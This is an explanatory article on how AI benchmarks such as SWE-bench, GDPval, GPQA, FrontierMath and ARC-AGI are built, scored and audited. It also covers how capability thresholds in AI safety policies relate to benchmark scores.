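# Benchmarks for specific AI capabilities and the thresholds at which capabilities matter

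## What a benchmark measures and what a capability threshold is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks stand in for some behaviour that people care about, such as answering chemistry questions, learning the rules of an unfamiliar game or fixing a bug in a program. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer or government has decided in advance to act, for example by tightening security before releasing a model. Much of the evidence on whether a system has reached a threshold comes from benchmark scores, but drawing that conclusion from a score takes several steps, and people often skip some of them.

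In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing dismissed the question "can machines think?" as too vague to discuss and proposed a game instead: a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game gives one judge's verdict on one machine, so it is not much use to an engineer comparing two versions of a system. Machine learning researchers settled on a narrower test. They split a collection of examples into a training set and a test set, let developers use the training set however they like, and rank the resulting models on the test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the field's "one simple trick". ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, turned image recognition into a contest of this kind around 2010. GLUE, a set of English-language tasks,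 did the same for language in 2018, and models had reached its ceiling within a year, according to Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*. MMLU, released in 2020, asks multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to genetics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year, where guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

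### The parts of a benchmark

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of asking a model to repair a login page that lets visitors in when the password field is empty. Two small test programs check whether the repair worked. One submits an empty password, the other submits no password at all, and the page must reject both.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from thousands of jobs like this one on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report faults there as "issues", and programmers submit repairs as "pull requests", often with new tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each repair and discarded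 every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

Each of these cases is an item. The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code from before the repair, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The human repairs changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place.

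To resolve an item, a model must produce a patch that applies without error, passes the tests that the human repair fixed, and passes the tests that check what already worked (a median of 51 per item). A patch that fails even one test gets no credit. The model's score is the percentage of items it resolves.

A model works on the items through a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets its limits. The crude harness of 2023 picked out some files by keyword search, and the model had to write its patch after reading them. Claude 2, the best performer in the main comparison, resolved 1.96% of the items. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human repair had changed, it resolved 4.8%, and when they also hid most of the irrelevant lines in those files, it resolved 5.9%. These easier conditions revealed part of the answer, but they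 tripled the score without any change to the model or the items.

Later harnesses let a model open files, run code and try again, but a published score still depends on the harness as well as the model. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench items that people checked for quality. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching the harness alone changed scores on it by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

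Benchmark results also depend on chance, since a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts. The probability that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the probability that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The higher figure is relevant when someone can easily pick out the attempt that worked, and the lower one when a customer expects the system to work every time.

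The remaining part of a benchmark is the human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks. Every SWE-bench item has a human solution, which proves that it is solvable, but Jimenez and colleagues did not measure how many of the issues a group of engineers could resolve. Epoch AI estimates that most items in SWE-bench Verified would take a human engineer less than an hour. This gives some indication of their difficulty, but not of how often a competent engineer new to the project would solve them correctly.

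### From behaviour to effect

Concluding from a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified that software firms will soon need fewer programmers requires four separate inferences. A reader must infer that the benchmark's items represent the behaviour of repairing faults, that the score accurately summarises performance on those items, that the score reflects an ability, and that this ability will reduce firms' need for programmers. Evidence for one of these inferences is not evidence for the next.

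Choosing test items to represent a behaviour raises the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. SWE-bench uses repairs to twelve popular open-source projects, which may differ from repairs to a bank's private code. It also leaves out every fault for which nobody wrote a test.

A benchmark score can understate or overstate a model's ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). Testers observe only performance. A model may score low because the harness is poor or because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers did too little to draw out its best work. It may also score high because it has already seen the answers. Epoch AI rates that risk as high for SWE-bench Verified, whose issues and repairs have been on the public internet for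 years.

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the last link fairly directly by checking whether projects would accept patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the twelve projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. METR used that figure as its human baseline, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would count as reaching 50% of the human level.

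Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed every test. On average, their approval rates were about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the fault. Without the human baseline, the gap would have looked larger, because rejections due to the maintainers' own inconsistency would have counted against the models.

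METR acknowledges that the finding has limits. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a first review. METR does not claim that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. The result is therefore limited evidence of the most these systems could do, but it is good evidence against reading a SWE-bench score as the share of real faults that a project could hand over to them. In an earlier study, METR also found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could resolve 40–52% of the Verified items.

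Repair tasks are probably a favourable case for this kind of inference, since they began as real work. Many benchmarks are further removed from it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. According to Lee, test designers prefer tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did them well.

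### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's behaviour depends on its propensities as well as its capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive arrangement but still produce poor ones because it favours people of a certain age or gender.

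The two also behave differently in the mathematics. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance that someone succeeds on an item as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty and a sets how steeply the chance rises. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. With a = 1, one further unit of ability lifts it to 73%, and more ability never hurts.

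A tendency can hurt on either side. Suppose a system has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a system that aims to earn the most should take the middle one. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore use a curve with two slopes,

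P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, l and u mark the edges of the band in which it does no damage, and A rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If u is infinitely large, too much of the tendency can never do harm and the formula for ability returns.

To test this, they wrote questions easy enough that ability should not be the obstacle, used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other, and estimated where each model ended up. Those estimates helped predict behaviour on other tasks, and combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The gain was uneven. Romero and colleagues report it for the tendency to answer without the necessary information, on tests where half the questions have no answer in the passage supplied. On other tasks, a given tendency may make no difference.

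That habit also matters for repair. If an issue omits a detail that a programmer would need, one model might guess and submit a patch while another stops and asks. SWE-bench scores both a missing patch and a wrong patch as zero, so guessing can't lower a model's score and will sometimes raise it. A maintainer who has to read the wrong patches might well prefer the model that asks.

### Three things people call a threshold

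People use the word "threshold" for different points between a model's benchmark score and the model's real-world effects. The table illustrates three of these uses with a hypothetical company that wants to let a model repair the company's own software.

| Term | Meaning | In the repair example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger result | A test score or finding that people take as evidence that a capability threshold is near or reached | The model resolves 80% of SWE-bench Verified |
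| Capability threshold | A described level of ability that its author ties to a decision | The model can keep a large program in working order without supervision; before using it, the company must install monitoring |
| Impact threshold | A level of ability around which effects in the world change much faster than ability does | Repairs become so dependable that maintainers stop reading them, and the number of repairs no longer depends on maintainers' hours |

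Any of these can occur without the others. A model could score 80% and set off the trigger while maintainers still rejected half of its passing patches, so it would be well short of working unsupervised. A model that could manage the whole program might score 72% because the company tested it in a weak harness, and the monitoring would start too late. A model might also have the described ability and change very little, because company policy still requires a person to approve every repair and the reviewers are already busy. The impact threshold could also be lower than the company supposed. If most faults are simple, a cheap model that fixes only those might transform software maintenance long before any model could maintain a large program alone.

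Published policies show similar gaps. A capability threshold may have no trigger result attached to it: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted Anthropic for defining one level of automated AI research quite precisely, as a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, without indicating how it would measure it. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.)

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold instead limits the harm itself. For instance, it might say that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Someone chooses that limit, whereas an impact threshold is a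 feature of the world that would have to be discovered, and it could be far from the chosen limit. Koessler and colleagues would like companies to use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions.

A policy can define a threshold by a model's abilities or by outcomes, and the choice affects which models meet it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two companies' wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could meet OpenAI's description but not Google DeepMind's. In April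 2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 as High and applied the safeguards for that level. Anterola and colleagues judge that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced earlier that month, also met OpenAI's description. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the test results triggered no requirements under it.

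## Choosing a behaviour and defining it so that it can be scored

The wording used to describe a capability causes problems before anyone sets a threshold, because researchers cannot observe "reasoning" or "planning" directly. Psychologists had the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, and they developed the idea of construct validity while trying to deal with it.

### Construct validity in psychology

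In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test, and distinguished four kinds of validation. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the newest, construct validity. A test has predictive validity if it forecasts something the tester cares about. For example, a test with wooden blocks may predict who will do a job well, even if the employer doesn't care how well applicants handle blocks. Concurrent validity is judged by comparing a test with another measure taken at about the same time, such as a multiple-choice spelling test with dictation. A test has content validity if its items systematically sample a defined set of tasks.

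Construct validity matters when no outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise exactly together, and 0 means no such relationship.) Researchers can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting what the test measures. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because it might measure academic ambition instead.

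Further studies can then separate the two explanations, anxiety and ambition. Correlations between the scores and acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and an established anxiety scale (0.68) would support the anxiety explanation. If the scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, ambition becomes less likely. When an expected correlation does not appear, either test may be flawed, or the theory that connects them may be wrong.

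Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the 1955 advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But the rankings often agreed as well across the two groups as within them.

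The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias, but it seems to belong with reasoning benchmarks. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

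Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a model's scores on almost everything. This effect alone could make reasoning and knowledge hard to separate. Their result is a good reason not to treat the two scores as independent, but it doesn't prove that the abilities are the same.

### Whether a finite test can stand for general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. After walking through its rooms, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that researchers made the same mistake as the museum when they treated high scores on ImageNet and GLUE as progress towards general vision or general language understanding.

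GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals and cut them to eight or nine, mainly for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. They did not work from a theory of what understanding a language involves. ImageNet's creators took its categories from a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of the images in one version of ImageNet came from the United States and about 1% from China.

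Better selection would fix some of this, but Raji and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no dataset can represent general ability, however much is added to it. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, content validity needs a defined set of tasks to sample from, and "everything people do with language" is not one. They seem right about content validity, but a finite test could still predict how models will rank on tasks outside it, and the overlap that Desai and colleagues found makes that plausible. Even so, a predicted ranking would not show whether a model can do a particular untested job.

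Raji and colleagues recommend reserving benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time to see what each contributes.

### How benchmark authors define what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark authors handle these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out the less relevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

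One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering the behaviour, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims. A second reviewer did the same for 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate, especially for questions that required judgement.

About 78% of the papers defined the behaviour they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 48% of these definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had little way to tell whether a small lead was due to luck. About 39% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get, and 32% compared models with a human baseline.

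Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the behaviour, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose representative items, explain any reuse of older data, prepare for items leaking into training data (contamination), compare models statistically, study the errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. Questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, show how items can be unrepresentative. Their numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

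Bean and colleagues also apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper that introduced GSM8K defines the task clearly and reports comparisons that were run several times, but it includes no error analysis. Models later did noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning.

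### Conditions for a good choice

These criticisms suggest six conditions that a behaviour and its test should meet:

- Other people can apply the definition. Two researchers working separately should agree on whether a new task belongs. Where no definition is generally accepted, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.
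- Someone can check the outcome, and another checker would usually reach the same verdict.
- Current models have room to improve. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks from their main analysis because the best model scored barely higher than the middle one. A test that every model fails completely is no better at telling them apart.
- The benchmark has a human baseline from comparable conditions.
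- There is no easier route to the answer than the behaviour itself. Recalling a leaked solution is one such route, and a rule of thumb that happens to fit every item is another.
- The result would inform a decision, which also settles how high a score needs to be. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff on this point: 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more.

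### From "planning" to a scored item

Planning is a typical candidate for a benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl mention the "ability to plan experiments" as a possible construct, and one benchmark in Bean and colleagues' review has models navigate two-dimensional game maps. Suppose a repair firm wants to know whether a model could plan an engineer's day. The firm might define planning as choosing an order of actions in advance to reach a goal, where an early choice can rule out a later one.

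The simplest test would list some jobs with their lengths and deadlines and ask for an order that meets every deadline. But if all the jobs are available from the start, sorting them by deadline works whenever any order works, so a model that knows this rule can pass without looking ahead.

The rule no longer holds if a job becomes available after the start. An item might read: "An engineer starts at 9:00 and must finish each job before beginning another. The door takes one hour and is due by 14:30. The boiler takes three hours and is due by 14:00. The lift takes one hour and is due by 11:00, but its part doesn't arrive until 10:00. In what order should the engineer do the jobs?"

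The only order that works is door, lift, boiler, with the last job ending at exactly 14:00. The boiler has the earliest deadline of the jobs available at 9:00, but starting with it makes the lift late. Waiting for the lift part and then doing the jobs in order of deadline makes the door late. A short program can check any answer by adding up the hours.

A random guess gets this item right one time in six, so the benchmark needs longer lists (eight jobs can be ordered in 40,320 ways). A model that always takes the shortest available job also gets it right, so the benchmark needs other items on which that rule fails. Each step from the word to the score has also left out part of what the word means.

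| Step | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word to definition | Ordering actions in advance to reach a set goal | Choosing the goal, and changing the plan when something goes wrong |
| Definition to task | Scheduling one engineer's jobs | Finding out which jobs need doing, and coordinating several people |
| Task to item | Three jobs with exact lengths | Travel, uncertain repair times, a customer who is out |
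| Answer to score | One point if the order meets every deadline, otherwise none | How late a job is, and the option of asking a customer for another half hour |

The firm could set a human baseline by giving working dispatchers the same items, time and tools. A high score by the model might then justify letting it draft the next day's schedule for a dispatcher to check, but would be poor evidence that it could run the dispatch desk.

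A model that can run code might try every possible order. The firm would not mind, since it only wants a schedule that works, but a psychologist studying foresight would have to exclude that method or change the definition.

### The cost of scoring that anyone can check

The planning task moved towards exact numbers and a single right order so that answers could be checked automatically. Published benchmarks seem similar. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks used exact matching, which accepts only answers identical to the stored one, for at least part of their scoring. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

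The scoring method can also affect which models look good. In one analysis by Desai and colleagues, a shared format (such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a model) predicted similar model rankings on two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare three attempts to test messier work, including the Remote Labor Index and *APEX-Agents* (2026). The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. It includes only projects whose results a judge can assess by looking or listening, which favours video, design and similar work. *APEX-Agents* has 480 tasks in law, consulting and investment banking, spread over 33 simulated workplaces. The model has to find what it needs among irrelevant files, and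 another model checks its answer against a list of facts, which keeps the grading fairly objective. Brand and Burnham cannot say how realistic this simulated clutter is.

The third benchmark, OpenAI's GDPval, supplies only the files a task requires. In all three, the model receives its instructions once and cannot ask a question or revise its work after feedback. Brand and Burnham expect rising scores to go along with real usefulness. But given these limits, they think even very high scores would show that people can delegate parts of a job to a model, not that the model can replace the person doing it.

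In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks differ in length, subject and required software as well as in messiness, so messiness alone may not explain the gaps between these scores. GDPval reports more direct evidence that messiness matters, because models performed worse when they were given less of the context for a task.

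### Many occupations or the most valuable fields

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used US economic statistics to choose occupations. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, looked for the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its work, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, could be done on a computer. GPT-4o judged which of each occupation's tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 benchmark tasks covering the 44 selected occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a client.

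For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled work by models and people. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time. Unlike exact matching, this method can credit good style and judgement, but each comparison took over an hour and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

The case for testing many occupations is that statistics on AI use arrive late, while tests can reveal what models are able to do in occupations where few people use them yet. The selection rule is also explicit, so critics can dispute or extend it. For example, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 further occupations.

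GDPval is less representative of the economy than its name suggests. It selects sectors by their share of GDP, but the public subset has five tasks for every occupation, so larger occupations count no more than smaller ones. It also leaves out physical work and anything that depends on talking to colleagues. In another version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues describe the content as "digital knowledge-work tasks", which is a better definition than the original title's "real-world economically valuable tasks".

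In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject sampling by GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the most capable models yield the highest returns. Their benchmark, released by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 2 November 2026, covers eleven fields: chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and the use of AI to improve AI. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

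GDPx also requires models to find the context they need. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, one finance task involves about 2,000 files from a simulated company takeover, and the usual time limit is eight hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, so the benchmark can still measure large improvements. This makes it more useful than GDPval for comparing the newest systems on long technical assignments. GDPval has the better sample for judging how widely AI could affect office work, although its tasks are too tidy to settle the question.

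The choice of fields in GDPx is based on a forecast about revenue and affects the results. Every field has equal weight. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish press report, says that GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when cybersecurity, biology and alignment are excluded. These are the three fields where safety filters sometimes interfere, so the overall ranking partly reflects what companies let their models do.

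Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Those two fields lower the averages but do almost nothing to distinguish the models. Opus 5.5 averaged 12% overall and nearly 15% across the other nine fields. Tamindir also reports that the 14 start-ups that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI companies, which gives them a commercial interest in the weaknesses the benchmark exposes.

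## Tests of reasoning, mathematics and learning new tasks

Grading a legal memo or a takeover analysis takes experts or long checklists. Most tests of reasoning avoid this by asking for one short answer, which a program compares with an answer key. The main weakness of these tests is that the key may be wrong, since few people can check the answers to very hard questions.

### Expert questions with an answer key

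GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, has 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that an intelligent non-specialist with a search engine would still get most of them wrong. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, spending over 30 minutes per question on average with free use of the web, while people who had or were working towards a PhD in the right field got 65%.

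Guessing alone gives 25%, so a low score overstates how much someone knows. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that simple model, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

When an expert disagrees with the answer key, either may be wrong. GPQA Diamond, the subset that AI companies usually report, addresses this by keeping only the 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most people outside the field got wrong. Two experts are unlikely to choose the same wrong option, so this removes many questions with wrong keys. But the experts who checked these questions have a perfect score on them by construction, so a fair human baseline would need new experts. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, which is the score expected from knowing about 19% of the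 answers and guessing the rest.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* to provide harder questions across more subjects. The benchmark has 2,500 questions and emphasises mathematics. Some questions include an image. Some are multiple-choice, while others need a short answer that matches the key. Contributors had to try each question on leading models, and the organisers rejected any that the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and the organisers and other experts made the final selection.

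Removing the questions that models can answer makes a test hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of draft questions have wrong keys and models can answer 80% of the others. Nearly all the questions with wrong keys remain, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, but only a fifth of the others do. Questions with wrong keys then make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%, of the test, and reviewers have to find them among questions that very few people can answer.

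After several smaller audits found faults in Humanity's Last Exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the auditors compared the results with the answer key. When a question looked faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and another group of experts chose between them or combined them.

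| Outcome of the audit | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and checked again | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% figure includes faults in the explanation, which do not affect the score, so it is not the share of answers that were incorrect. The auditors also attempted repairs only in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, so a question from another field could be marked uncertain because they lacked the means to settle it.

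The errors still affected scores. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain probably came from marking correct answers as correct, and some may have come from adding missing information, which makes a question easier. The audit could also have missed errors where the models gave the same wrong answer as the answer key, because their answers would not have revealed a problem. Most of the auditors worked at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, although experts made the final decisions.

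### Mathematics with an exact answer

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems that take specialists hours or days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model can run code as it works, and then submits a small program that must produce the answer within 30 seconds. The answer is usually a whole number or an algebraic expression. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

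*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, explains that contributors' questions can be abstract, but each answer must be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. This makes a lucky guess practically impossible. Nobody has to read a proof to check the answers, so the benchmark can have hundreds of problems.

But a model can sometimes find a number without being able to prove that it is right. To work out how many arrangements of 100 objects satisfy some condition, for example, a model might count them for 3, 4 and 5 objects, spot a pattern and extrapolate. Epoch AI had reviewers look for such shortcuts. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* objects more broadly that contests with numerical answers require different skills from proof-based contests and from a mathematician's job. A high FrontierMath score is therefore better evidence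 that a model can answer hard questions than that it can develop a theory.

*First Proof* (2026), by contrast, requires proofs. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. In its second round, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), 30 referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, a referee passed at least one proof. The referees could also assess novelty and clarity, but testing each new system requires organising the refereeing again.

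FrontierMath's answer key turned out to be much less reliable than its creators had thought. An early second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set followed on 12 June, after a human review:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
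|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In all, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were changed or removed. The early reviewers may have missed so many errors because it is easy to repeat a mistake when reading through an author's solution, while solving the problem from scratch could take days. Once models could solve many of the problems, a second independent answer became easy to get.

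If a third of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores about 67%, and a model that solves 60% of the problems with correct keys appears to solve 40% overall. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The earlier rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the earlier scores. OpenAI's funding of the original benchmark also creates a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them.

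### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Even with corrected answer keys, these exams partly measure how much a model has already learned. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two Go programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they are equally skilled.

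François Chollet released the first ARC puzzles with his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every hollow shape, for example. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid, and every cell has to be right. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so that a wide education gives little advantage.

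*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the history of the three versions.

| Version | Task | Typical human time | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that have several steps or interact | 300 seconds per puzzle | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest |
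| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn and win an unfamiliar game without instructions | 7.4 minutes per attempt at a game | 0.50% for the best model at release, which later models far exceeded |

The 2020 winner used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Ordinary language models did badly on the first version for years. Progress came from systems that reasoned at length or kept training while working on a puzzle.

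By 2025 the foundation suspected that models had learned the puzzle format in training. A company can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the code. This suggests that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles, but not necessarily the secret ones used for scoring.

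The third version therefore changes the format and makes the secret games unlike the public ones. Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, and is not told what these controls do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers allowed an easy first level but rejected any other level that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

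### Scoring by the number of actions

On ARC-AGI-3 a model gets full credit only if it wins about as economically as people do. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

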